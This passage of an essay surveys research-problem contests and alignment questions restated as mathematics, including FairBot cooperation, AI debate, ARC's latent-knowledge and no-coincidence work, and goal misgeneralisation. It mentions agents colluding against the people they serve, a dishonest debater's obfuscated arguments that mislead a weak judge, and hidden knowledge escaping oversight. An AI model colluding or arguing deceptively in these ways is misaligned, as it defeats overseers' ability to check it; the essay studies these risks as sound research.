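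The organisers compared the entries with two existing programs. MegaBLAST, a widely used tool from the US National Institutes of Health, identified 72 per cent of the segments correctly, and idAb, which one of the organisers had written for this task, identified 77 per cent. Thirty entrants beat MegaBLAST and 16 beat idAb. Eight reached 80 per cent, close to the theoretical maximum, which is below 100 per cent because some sequences have changed too much for anyone to recover their origin.

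The gains in speed were much larger. On a million sequences, MegaBLAST took 15,623 seconds and idAb took 2,845 seconds. Entries at least as accurate as these programs took 89 seconds on average, and the three fastest took 16 seconds.

This is strong evidence that people who know almost nothing about a field can solve one of its problems, but weaker evidence that abstraction was the reason. Lakhani and colleagues did not run a second contest with the biology left in, and they also gave entrants money, clean data, an immediate score and rivals to beat. MegaBLAST was a general-purpose tool, and a small academic team had written idAb, so a large group of competitive programmers might have produced something faster even from a problem statement full of immunology. They might not have entered, though, and we can't tell from the contest how many would have.

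In the best-known study of InnoCentive, published in 2010, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani reported that outsiders had solved many problems that defeated the clients' own research staff, and that winners often came from fields far from the problem. In *Identifying Viable "Need–Solution Pairs"*, von Hippel and von Krogh interpret this result to mean that each solver knew a different part of the range of possible solutions. The problem statements must have been clear enough for people in distant fields to recognise that they had something to offer. But Jeppesen and Lakhani's study also did not compare different statements of one problem, so we can't tell from it which features of the wording made this possible.

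### Later contests in biology

*Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* (Hill, Loh and colleagues, 2017) describes a genetics contest on the same website in which entrants learned more about the original field. The goal was to speed up PLINK, a popular program that searches for links between genes and diseases. The researchers told entrants that the application was genetics but described the main task in general mathematical terms. They also took the relevant function out of about 98,000 lines of code and converted the genetic data into plain numbers.

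The contest drew 320 participants, and 56 of them submitted code, about one in six, the same share as in the antibody contest. This is not a proper comparison because the tasks and prizes differed, but naming the application didn't obviously deter people. The five winners made the calculation 18 to 45 times faster.

Before writing the statement, Hill and colleagues measured how long each part of PLINK took. The calculation they wanted to improve took about 80 per cent of the running time, so even cutting its time to zero would have made the whole analysis only five times faster. They therefore held further contests for other parts of the program and ran many copies in parallel. Together, the improvements cut a full analysis from 4.8 hours to 29 seconds. In few research problems can a seeker calculate in advance how much a perfect solution to one part would improve the whole.

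Solvers given an abstract problem can still discover facts about the field for themselves. *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* (Blasco, Endres and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to sort antibody sequences into related groups. The existing program compared every sequence with every other. The winner noticed that some families of antibodies never ended up in the same group and that certain others always did, so the winner's program could skip most comparisons. It sorted 100,000 sequences in 1.8 seconds on one processor core, a task that had previously taken more than 54 hours of processor time.

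Solvers may also find patterns in the test data that don't hold in the field. In the original antibody contest, one successful technique favoured shorter strings from set B, which tended to score well. An entrant who knows the strings only as letters can't tell whether a pattern like this comes from biology or from how someone prepared the files. Lakhani and colleagues warn that entrants will find such accidents and probably exploit them, so organisers need to be very careful with the data.

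A second contest that Blasco and colleagues describe shows that an answer can score very well and still not bring a benefit the seeker hoped for. The Connectivity Map is a large database that researchers use to find relationships between drugs, genes and diseases. To save money, its creators measure about 1,000 genes in each sample and estimate the activity of some 11,000 others. Competitors tried to improve these estimates, and 55 of the 88 beat the existing method, by as much as 50 per cent.

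The organisers then used the winning program to fill in data from about 46,000 samples, and checked whether the database had become better at recovering relationships that biologists already expected to find. They found no significant difference. The new estimates were still useful for comparing the database with data from elsewhere, which was one of the contest's aims. The other aim was to find relationships, and the contest scored accuracy only as a proxy for that, so the organisers consider the question unsettled. Solvers who saw only a table of numbers could hardly have raised that question.

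Blasco and colleagues conclude from their experience that detail about the field discourages people from entering but gives entrants useful clues, though they measured neither effect. Other researchers have tested how a problem statement affects the number or quality of entries, but rarely both at once.

### Effects on the number of entries

Ehls, Fretschner and colleagues, in *On the "right" problem formulation*, ran a large experiment in an audio manufacturer's online community. They asked members for ways to make headphones more comfortable and randomly varied what the request contained. Some versions explained the need behind the request, and some listed requirements for a solution. The researchers also varied whether other users or the company's experts would judge the ideas.

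The problem stayed the same, but the most successful version drew almost twice as many submissions as the least successful. Adding requirements seemed to help. Giving the community a part in the judging seemed to help too, so part of the effect came from something other than the description of the problem. The members were already interested in sound equipment, and a version that appeals to them might not appeal to a chemist or a statistician.

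More detail can also reduce participation, depending on the kind of detail. In *The Role of Problem Specification in Crowdsourcing Contests for Design Problems*, Jiang, Huang and Beil distinguish "conceptual objectives" from "execution guidelines". An objective for a logo might be to suggest reliability, while a guideline might list the colours to use. They modelled mathematically how designers respond to each, then tested the model on data from real contests, including a change that served as a natural experiment. Adding objectives eventually reduced the number of participants, while adding guidelines led each participant to put more effort into trying out designs.

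This doesn't contradict the headphone experiment, because a requirement for headphones is different from an objective for a logo. Advice to "give more detail" or "give less" is probably too crude to be worth testing. *Problem Constraints in Ideation Contests* (2024) divides constraints into those on inputs, process and outputs, and reports that the number of ideas varies with both the type and the number of constraints.

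A seeker usually wants one very good answer, and more entries can raise the chance of getting it. If each entry has the same independent chance *q* of being good enough, the chance that at least one of *n* entries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. With *q* at 1 per cent, the chance is roughly 40 per cent for 50 entries and 63 per cent for 100. But if the wording that doubles the number of entries also halves *q*, because it leaves out something that would have helped, the chance drops back to roughly 40 per cent and the seeker has twice as many entries to read.

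The formula also overestimates a large crowd's chance of success. All the entrants work from the same statement, so their chances are not independent. If the statement leaves out a requirement that nobody could guess, they may all fail, however many there are.

### Effects on the quality of entries

The most direct test of abstract wording is a small study, *Designing Crowdsourcing Innovation effectively* (Karahan, Mackeprang and Tebbe, 2020). It presented one real innovation problem in technical terms, in abstract terms and through a metaphor. Seventy-four participants produced 418 ideas, and six experts rated how original and how feasible each one was. The abstract and metaphorical versions led to more original ideas than the technical version. On feasibility, the technical version did better than the metaphorical version and about as well as the abstract one.

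In these results, the abstract statement led to more original ideas with no obvious loss of feasibility, which is encouraging for advocates of restatement. But the results cover only one problem, and experts gave their opinions of ideas that nobody had to make work. Such ratings may miss proposals that look feasible on paper but would fail because of a detail the abstract statement left out.

The larger study by Chaffois and colleagues looked at examples in the instructions. On eYeka, a website that collects ideas for consumer brands, 613 people submitted 1,682 ideas in response to 35 questions about food and drink. Fifteen of the questions set no limits. Nine suggested a kind of idea to pursue and gave an innovative example, and eleven gave an unoriginal example and told people to avoid ideas like it. All three groups of questions averaged between 45 and 49 ideas per question, but the quality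 of the ideas differed.

Telling people what to avoid multiplied the odds of a highly original idea by 1.59 compared with setting no limits. Suggesting a direction made no clear difference to originality, but it multiplied the odds of a highly feasible idea by 5.16 and of a highly valuable one by 2.27. The researchers had expected an unoriginal example to hold people back, because earlier experiments had found that people unconsciously copy examples they see. An explicit instruction not to copy the example may have prevented this.

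The results call for some caution. Each type of instruction came with different questions, so the comparison is less clean than one that rewords a single problem. One expert rated most of the ideas, and there were no prizes. The estimated odds of a highly feasible idea were about a hundredth as high with prohibitions as without limits, a suspiciously large effect that may be partly due to the particular questions.

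Still, the study suggests a use for the history of failed attempts that Spradlin wants in a problem statement. Seekers often worry that newcomers who read about old approaches will stick to them. Presenting those approaches as ones to avoid may lead newcomers to different ideas, though perhaps ones that are harder to carry out.

Jiang, Huang and Beil measured the quality of the best entry, which is closer to what most seekers care about than the average. Quality rose steadily with more guidelines on execution, but adding objectives eventually lowered it. They recommend giving as many guidelines as possible and only a moderate number of objectives. This makes sense for a design contest, where the client already knows a good deal about what it likes. But a seeker with an unsolved scientific problem may have no useful guidelines to give, and any it does give may steer solvers towards methods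 that have already failed.

### When the problem should stay open

Von Hippel and von Krogh argue that people often discover a need and its solution together, whereas everyone discussed so far has assumed that the seeker should write the problem down before anyone starts solving it. For example, in 1970 Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, was carrying two heavy suitcases through an airport when he saw a worker roll a machine along on a wheeled skid. He realised that luggage needed wheels. Sadow had not set out to make heavy suitcases easier to move, and recognised the problem only when he saw the solution.

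They picture needs and solutions as two landscapes. Height on the first shows how much someone would gain if a need were met, and height on the second shows what a solution would cost. A need and a solution make a viable pair if the gain is at least as large as the cost. When the problem statement is fixed, solvers search for solutions to a single need, so they may miss a better pair that starts from a slightly different need.

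For example, if a firm asks for a cheaper way to make a chemical it uses in production, solvers will look for one. If it asked them to reconsider its whole production process, somebody might find a way to do without the chemical. Spradlin describes a client who asked for a lubricant for its machinery when the better question may have been whether it needed a new way to make its product. He recommends repeatedly asking why before writing the problem statement. Von Hippel and von Krogh doubt that this is enough, because there is no natural place to stop asking, and each answer allows different solutions.

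The most serious objection to abstraction may be that a seeker can't tell which details a solver needs without knowing which approach the solver will take. Suppose a car won't start and its owner has a meeting in town. Someone who plans to redesign the part that failed needs detailed knowledge of the car, while someone who plans to get the owner to the meeting by train needs only a timetable. Outsiders are valuable largely because they may take an unexpected approach, so a seeker who removes every detail that seems irrelevant may remove the one that an outsider could have used.

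Von Hippel and von Krogh recount a study of two new factory machines that designers built to fixed specifications. Both failed repeatedly in use, most often because the specification had left out something about conditions in the factory. Von Hippel and von Krogh add that a longer specification wouldn't easily have prevented this, because what designers need to know changes as they work.

They admit that they have only illustrative examples to show that finding needs and solutions together is common or effective, and they propose experiments that would give solvers progressively more of the need behind a problem and compare the results. Such experiments would also be a good test of how much abstraction is too much. They also accept that writing the problem first may be more efficient when technical or organisational limits leave only a small range of needs worth considering. The antibody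 contest fits this description well, because the biologists knew exactly which output they wanted and had little to gain from asking programmers whether they should want something else.

A contest can let solvers revise the problem statement. For *Towards a Better Understanding of Solving Complex Problems Through Innovation Contests*, Vrolijk (2022) spent several years studying NASA's work with outsiders, including its Centennial Challenges prize contests. He found that seekers and solvers share the work of formulating a problem. Solvers reformulated NASA's problems in ways that let them use their own expertise, which led to useful solutions.

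NASA's experts also put a lot of work into formulating problems. For a contest on turning carbon dioxide into glucose, they had to consider how large the system could be, how pure the product should be, how fast entrants should produce it, and whether to exclude biological methods. According to Vrolijk, the experts in such cases could impose a limit, reward designs of a certain kind while allowing others, or write a requirement broad enough to cover many designs. Their choice depended on how much they knew about possible solutions and about what the solvers could do.

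He also found that teams were more likely to win if they hoped to do business in NASA's industry. The programmers in the antibody contest didn't appear to be interested in immunology, and didn't need to be. But one of NASA's contests was about a system for building houses on another planet, which takes years of work and can't be reduced to a score on a website. For problems like this, a seeker may need people who are willing to become insiders and keep talking to the seeker as the problem changes.

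### From contests to open research questions

The biology contests support premise 1, that people can make progress on a problem without knowing what it is about, in an important case. The best results came from tasks that already had a working program and needed a faster or more accurate one. The organisers knew that a solution existed, and a computer could test within minutes whether a new one was better. Blasco and colleagues point out that automatic feedback requires an agreed measure of how good a solution is, and that many problems in computational biology lack one.

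Researchers can sometimes create the missing test. In the study of how populations evolved, nobody knows the true history behind most real data. *GHIST 2024*, a tournament on inferring that history from genomes, used simulated populations, whose histories are known, so the organisers could check the answers. They note that modern simulations capture enough features of real data to be informative. But the contest problem is still an idealised model, and a method that works on simulated genomes may depend on an assumption that is false of real ones.

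Lakhani and colleagues recommend contests especially when a computational problem is slowing down a scientist's work but is not the main point of the research. This sensible limit excludes many of the questions for which alignment researchers want outside help. Biologists can replace genes with strings because they already know which features of a gene matter for the task, whereas for the robot that should have no side effects, deciding which changes in the room matter is most of the problem.

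Mathematical questions avoid one of these difficulties because a proof can be checked without test data. A seeker can therefore ask about something that nobody has solved or simulated and still recognise a correct answer. But checking the proof confirms only the theorem as stated, so it won't show whether the seeker left out an assumption that matters in practice.

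## Alignment questions stated as mathematics

Premise 2 is that researchers can state important alignment questions precisely in the terms of other fields. Mathematics sets the strictest standard, because every term in a proof must be defined. Researchers have nevertheless turned several worries about AI into questions for logicians, complexity theorists and probabilists. Some of these questions now have answers, though what the answers imply for the original worries is less clear.

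### Logic: programs that read each other's code

AI agents have begun to buy, sell and negotiate for people, and two of them might cheat each other when both would have gained by cooperating. The standard model of this failure is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play only once and can't see how the other decides, the rational choice in game theory is to defect.

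Programs can escape this because they can read each other's source code before choosing. Levine starts with CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code exactly matches its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no defector can take advantage of one. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically if that program's code has one extra space.

FairBot instead bases its choice on the opponent's behaviour. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. If everything PA proves about the programs is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

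In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and four colleagues proved that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. The outcome is less obvious in this case because each copy needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on a proof about the first, so one might expect both searches to fail.

Their argument uses Löb's theorem, which was the obstacle for MIRI's self-replacing program. Let □φ mean "PA can prove φ". By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove □φ → φ, then PA can prove φ. The argument runs as follows.

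1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose PA can prove φ. Then each FairBot will eventually find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and will cooperate too. So φ is true.
3. Step 2 is elementary reasoning about two programs, and PA can reproduce it. So PA can prove □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove φ.
5. The proof therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

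The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence ψ, constructed by Gödel's methods, that PA can prove equivalent to □ψ → φ. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and hence φ. PA can prove this implication, which is written □ψ → □φ. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, it gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So PA proves ψ, and therefore φ.

FairBot as described may search forever for a proof. The mathematician Andrew Critch analysed a version that considers only proofs up to length *k*, and showed that two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. In July 2026 Critch corrected a hypothesis in that work after an AI model found a gap, and a version of the theorem now has a computer-checked proof. Levine's first open problem is to determine how large *k* must be, which matters because the cooperation would be useless in practice if *k* had to be enormous.

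FairBot is an idealised model of an AI agent. It is short enough to reason about, and the code it reads is guaranteed to be the code its opponent will run. A neural network is mostly a huge table of weights, and nobody knows how to prove much about what one will do. The theorem still refutes the general claim that players in a one-shot dilemma have to defect. It doesn't establish whether that result is welcome, and Levine points out that agents able to read each other could also collude against the people they work for, perhaps without those people noticing.

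### Complexity theory: a weak judge and two strong debaters

Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot was hard to supervise because asking a person about every object would take too much of that person's time. A person may not be able to judge a more capable system's answers at all. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that judging a debate would be easier than answering the question unaided.

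In the formal version, the judge is an algorithm that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited ability. Which questions can the judge settle correctly if both debaters play as well as possible?

A board game shows why debate helps the judge so much. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 100 moves. The judge can't examine every line of play, but if one debater answers yes and the other no, they can play the game out, with the first playing White. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see whether White wins within the limit. The debater with the correct answer can always win the debate.

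A polynomial-time judge can settle the questions in the class NP if one expert supplies a written proof. Having two competing debaters instead lets the judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. They had studied interactive proofs since the 1980s, so their field already had tools for working on the worry about human supervision once it was restated in these terms.

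Real debaters have limits, however, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious consequence called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and a dishonest debater claims it is prime. The debater splits the range of possible factors in half and argues that neither half contains a factor. The opponent chooses a half to challenge, the debater splits that half in the same way, and after about a thousand rounds the judge tests a single number by division.

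The honest opponent can know that the conclusion is false, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to win, the opponent must choose the half with the factor every time, and no published method can factor such a number in a practical time on today's computers. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the factor is. In this example the judge could run one of the fast tests, but many questions have no such shortcut. UK AISI describes the general problem as one where a dishonest player can produce an argument in polynomial time that an honest player would need exponential time to refute.

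In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a way round this called prover-estimator debate. The prover answers the question and divides the argument for the answer into smaller claims. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

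If an argument has 1,000 steps and neither player can tell which one is false, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9 per cent. This is a fair estimate for each step, so the prover can't gain by disputing any. But if the steps were independent, the chance that all 1,000 were true would be only about 37 per cent, which is too low to establish the conclusion. To win, the prover needs an argument whose conclusion still holds despite small errors in the estimates, for instance because several independent pieces of evidence support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability.

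They proved that, under assumptions of this kind, the prover's claims are correct most of the time once the game is in equilibrium, so that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists what remains unsatisfactory about the result:

- The estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor.
- The proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm.
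- The prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which claim to pursue.
- If part of an argument is unstable, the theorem assumes that everyone knows which part.

Researchers can work on some of the resulting questions without any knowledge of AI. For example, the amount of computation the estimator needs is a product of several factors, and a complexity theorist could try to remove one or prove that it is necessary. Other questions are less self-contained. The theorem requires evidence that is independent in a certain sense, and whether two pieces of evidence from an AI system meet this condition probably depends on their subject.

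The problem of human error can also be stated mathematically. Repeated questioning can reduce random mistakes, but people may also be consistently wrong about certain topics. UK AISI suggests the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions. A debate protocol could then check whether mistakes on such a fraction would reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if so.

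Debate theory is an idealised model, and it uses correct answers as a proxy for the honesty that the team at UK AISI wants from AI systems. On a question that debate can't settle correctly, an honest system would give its best guess, but the present theorems allow a system to output anything. The team has proposed a tentative formal definition of honesty and asks others to find a better one. A theorem about an equilibrium also doesn't show that training will reach it, which is part of a wider gap between theory and real training.

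### From hidden knowledge to a conjecture about circuits

In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose first report introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera. People watching the screen still see a diamond, though the system's internal calculations may take account of the theft. The problem is how to train the system to report information like this that the cameras don't show.

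The obvious way to train a system to report what it knows is to reward answers that people judge correct, but the training data can't distinguish such a system from one that predicts what people will believe. People can judge only the cases they understand, and in those cases both systems give the same answers. ARC offered a prize for proposals, but the problem had no formal statement because nobody could define what it means for a network to know something.

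ARC then turned to explanations of a network's behaviour, a related idea that might be easier to define. The camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. If people had a good explanation of the system's usual predictions, they might notice when a new prediction has a different cause, without first defining knowledge.

Such an explanation can't be a full proof, since networks are too complicated. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed using heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose one part of a circuit outputs 1 on half of all inputs, and another part does so on a third. A first estimate is that both output 1 on a sixth of inputs, but this has to change if someone notices that the second part contains a copy of the first.

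The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that networks never behave in surprising ways without a reason, and all this would be of little use if they sometimes did. Neyman tried to make that belief precise in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove one.

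The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and never give two different inputs the same output. A reversible circuit on strings of 3*n* bits has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

For a random circuit, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is therefore about 1,024, and the chance of finding none is about *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

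According to the computational no-coincidence conjecture, every circuit with the property has a reason that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V* that receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property *P*, some advice of polynomial length makes *V* accept
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

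If *V* had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Allowing some mistakes on random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker and, according to Neyman, probably new.

ARC went through several versions before this one. The first concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. A checker could get that right by trying a few inputs, and many random circuits give the same output every time, so the property wasn't surprising. A complexity theorist might have solved this version quickly without teaching ARC anything about explanations. The second version used circuits with 2*n* input bits and *n* output bits that never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs was no longer enough to check the property, but random circuits of that kind still didn't behave like random functions.

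No proof or disproof seems to have appeared by December 2026, but there are partial results. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest replacing circuits with neural networks. They prove that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the nonlinear function each unit applies averages zero on normally distributed inputs. Using neural networks brings the conjecture closer to the systems ARC cares about, though a network with random weights hasn't learned anything.

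In its list of open problems, UK AISI asks solvers to prove the conjecture. But Neyman, the ARC researcher who posed it, suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The more realistic aim is to find a particular *V* that appears to work. An outsider who reads only UK AISI's one-line request could spend years on a goal that Neyman thinks is probably out of reach.

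The conjecture is an idealised model of a belief behind ARC's research, that the behaviour of trained networks always has an explanation. A proof wouldn't explain any real network, and the advice that satisfies *V* wouldn't have to describe the circuit's structure. ARC would learn more from a disproof, which might lead it to give up on explaining networks in this way. Neither result would reveal what information a network holds about the diamond.

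### A formal stand-in for an undefined word

In 2025 ARC moved to a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to estimate a network's average behaviour from its internal structure at least as well as running it on random inputs would. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests will probably miss it. An estimate based on the weights might reveal the danger before anyone has seen an example.

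ARC's matching sampling principle is that such a "mechanistic" estimator exists for every type of network and every degree of precision. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, thinks academics could easily divide this work, because each could take a kind of computation they already understand, such as Turing machines or a system from condensed matter physics. ARC already has a method that is more efficient than sampling for one simple type of network with random weights.

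ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Winer offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole network or in any part of it. A physicist may need several conversations with ARC to learn which estimators count as mechanistic, so this part of the problem isn't yet precise.

ARC looked for a formal property that could replace the undefined word "mechanistic". The squared error of an average over *n* random samples shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the sum of these errors over all *n* grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better, so that its squared errors had a finite sum. People or AI systems could then have searched for estimators with this property without needing to define "mechanistic".

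The plan failed in December 2026. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample disproves one form of the conjecture and shows that the main form is very likely false, but it does not refute the matching sampling principle itself.

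Another weakness of the stand-in was that an estimator could satisfy it without being mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often achieve the same finite total this way. ARC still finds the property a useful hint to give to AI systems, and the conjecture did hold for several kinds of problem, including estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

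### Levine's problems for each field

Levine arranges *Math for AI Safety* by mathematical field, because someone who comes to alignment from mathematics may not want to learn ARC's history first. It has sections on logic and game theory, probability and causality, algebra, and analysis and geometry. Each explains why the subject matters for safety, describes at least one theorem, and ends with one or more open problems. AI models drafted and vetted the first problems in an accompanying online collection.

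The section on probability covers what an agent believes about the world and whether people can learn this by watching it. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one can work. An experimenter sets the variable so that the first treatment can work with probability α and otherwise the second can, then gradually raises α. If the agent switches from the second treatment to the first at α = 0.6, it must expect 0.6 times the first treatment's cure rate to equal 0.4 times the second's. The experimenter can then infer that the agent considers the first treatment two thirds as effective as the second.

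Richens and Everitt turned this trick into a theorem. If an agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the world that matter to its goal. The proof assumes that the experimenter knows the goal and can ask for the agent's exact probabilities. Levine poses the open problem of how many ordinary observations would be enough instead, and suggests starting with two variables.

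The section on algebra covers a problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. If only a few concepts are active at once, a classical theorem shows how to recover them from known directions, but nobody knows the directions in a trained network. Levine asks when a common method finds the right directions and when it merges two concepts that tend to occur together.

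### The agent that moved right

The last problem in the survey, MAIS-08, starts from a well-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and when they later moved it, the agent still ran to the right. It could still play well, but it had learned a goal its designers didn't intend. As with the diamond, two rules fitted the training data equally well, in this case collecting the coin and running to the right, and nobody had chosen between them.

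The informal question is how to predict which rule a trained system will follow when its circumstances change. Levine turned this into a mathematical problem by making the changes below.

| | Original experiment | MAIS-08 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Levels of a video game | Positions on a line | Shrunk |
| Learner | A deep network | A two-layer network | Shrunk |
| Training | Trial and error, with a reward for the coin | Imitation of the best moves | Reward dropped |
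| Coin in training | Always at the right end | Random in a fraction ε of episodes | Made adjustable |
| Rules considered | Anything the network might learn | "Move right" and "go to the coin" | Fixed at two |
| Question | What goal did it learn? | Which way does it move in one test state? | Fixed |
| Answer | An observed failure | A probability over random starting weights | Made exact |

The solver has to find a formula for this probability in terms of ε, the network's width, and how the input encodes the positions. Shrinking the world to a line probably loses little, because the agent can still confuse the two rules. Dropping the reward may matter more, because an agent that learns by trial and error partly determines its own training data, while a network that imitates somebody else's moves does not. For example, once the agent has started running right, it sees more of what lies on the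 right.

Levine also asks about a single move instead of about goals, so the solver doesn't have to define what a goal is. This makes the problem precise, but a network that passes the test might still be following some third rule that happens to point towards the coin in that state.

It is already a theorem that, for linear policies, the encoding determines which rule the agent follows and the starting weights make no difference. In one example, the coin is always on the right in training. The agent receives the number 1 and the distance *d* to the coin, in squares, with *d* negative if the coin is on the left. It moves right if *u* + *vd* is positive, and training sets the weights *u* and *v*.

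The training method Levine specifies pushes a linear rule towards the one that gets the training examples right by the widest margin. The training example with the smallest margin is a coin one square away, with inputs (1, 1), so *u* and *v* end up in equal proportion. The agent then moves right if 1 + *d* is positive. If the coin is two squares to the left, the sum is −1, and the agent moves left, towards the coin.

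If we instead measure the distance in units of two squares, the closest call becomes (1, ½), so *u* is twice *v*, and the agent moves right if 1 + *d*/4 is positive, with *d* still in squares. With the coin two squares to the left, the sum is ½, so the agent moves right, away from the coin. Both agents trained on the same games and made no mistakes in them. The choice of units determined which rule each one learned, though few designers would think of it as a decision about goals.

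Standard results for infinitely wide networks lead to the same conclusion when their conditions hold. The problem is open for networks of finite width, even with a width of two and no randomly placed coins.

MAIS-08 is a special case of the question of how trained systems behave in new circumstances, and an idealised model of the agent in the video game. A solution would show exactly how the encoding and the starting weights combine in one small network. It could disprove a general theory of these failures that gave the wrong answer even for this network, but it wouldn't predict what a large language model will do.

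### Proving that something is impossible

Stating a problem precisely also makes it possible to prove that it has no solution. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) begins with a chatbot that refuses to help someone upset a coworker. If the person instead asks what a hostile coworker might do, to be prepared, the chatbot provides a list that a hostile coworker could use. Could a cleverer chatbot find advice that always helps a sincere person and never helps a hostile one?

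They model the two people as a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules but have limited computing power. An AI with unlimited power publishes advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that it can't meet all three of these conditions:

- In every game, the defender learns enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to work out his.
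- Both receive the same advice, and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof uses the fact that finding a best strategy from scratch is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, but in almost all such games, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is probably much easier. An attacker who can solve such equations and do whatever the defender can is therefore able to use advice meant for the defender to find his own strategy.

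Zero-sum games are only one kind of human conflict, but they are enough to refute the idea that a good enough AI could always help one side alone. The theorem gives the AI unlimited power, which makes the result stronger because a weaker system couldn't do better. But it rules out only perfect help, and leaves open whether slightly worse advice could be much less dangerous.

Mattsson and colleagues also give an example where careful publication helps the defender. In this game the players don't know which of four equally likely states they are in. In two of the states only the defender's choice matters, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If the AI announces the state only when the defender's choice matters, her expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If it always announces the state, her expected payoff stays at 1/2.

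A developer can read the theorem as a list of options. Some companies already limit their most capable models to approved users at first, which amounts to giving up the third condition. A developer could also accept less helpful advice, though competition makes that unattractive.

### When a problem is ready to send out

These examples support premise 2 for parts of alignment. Researchers have stated real worries precisely enough for mathematicians to work on them, and mathematicians have proved theorems. But most of the restatements are idealised models and none is a reduction, so someone who knows AI will have to work out what the answers imply for the original worry.

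A problem can also be precise and still need a solver who understands its purpose. UK AISI's questions about prover-estimator debate include whether a particular bound is the best possible and whether stability is the right notion to use. A complexity theorist can settle the first without help, but answering the second requires knowing what kinds of argument people and AI systems will actually make. One of Levine's geometry problems requires the solver to find the right definition of a quantity before proving anything about it. The stability question and Levine's problem are both good research questions, but the people who pose them should expect to stay in touch with whoever takes them on.

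Levine's smaller cases help at an earlier stage. For the FairBot problem, the suggested case is to write a program that searches for short proofs and record the smallest *k* at which two given agents cooperate. If the agents never cooperated, or did so for a trivial reason, a newcomer could learn within days that the problem statement needed more work.

ARC's researchers and visitors spent about a person-year on the conjecture about estimators. Hilton and colleagues now think this was a mistake they could have recognised at the time, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work and writing, including deciding what the next problem should be.

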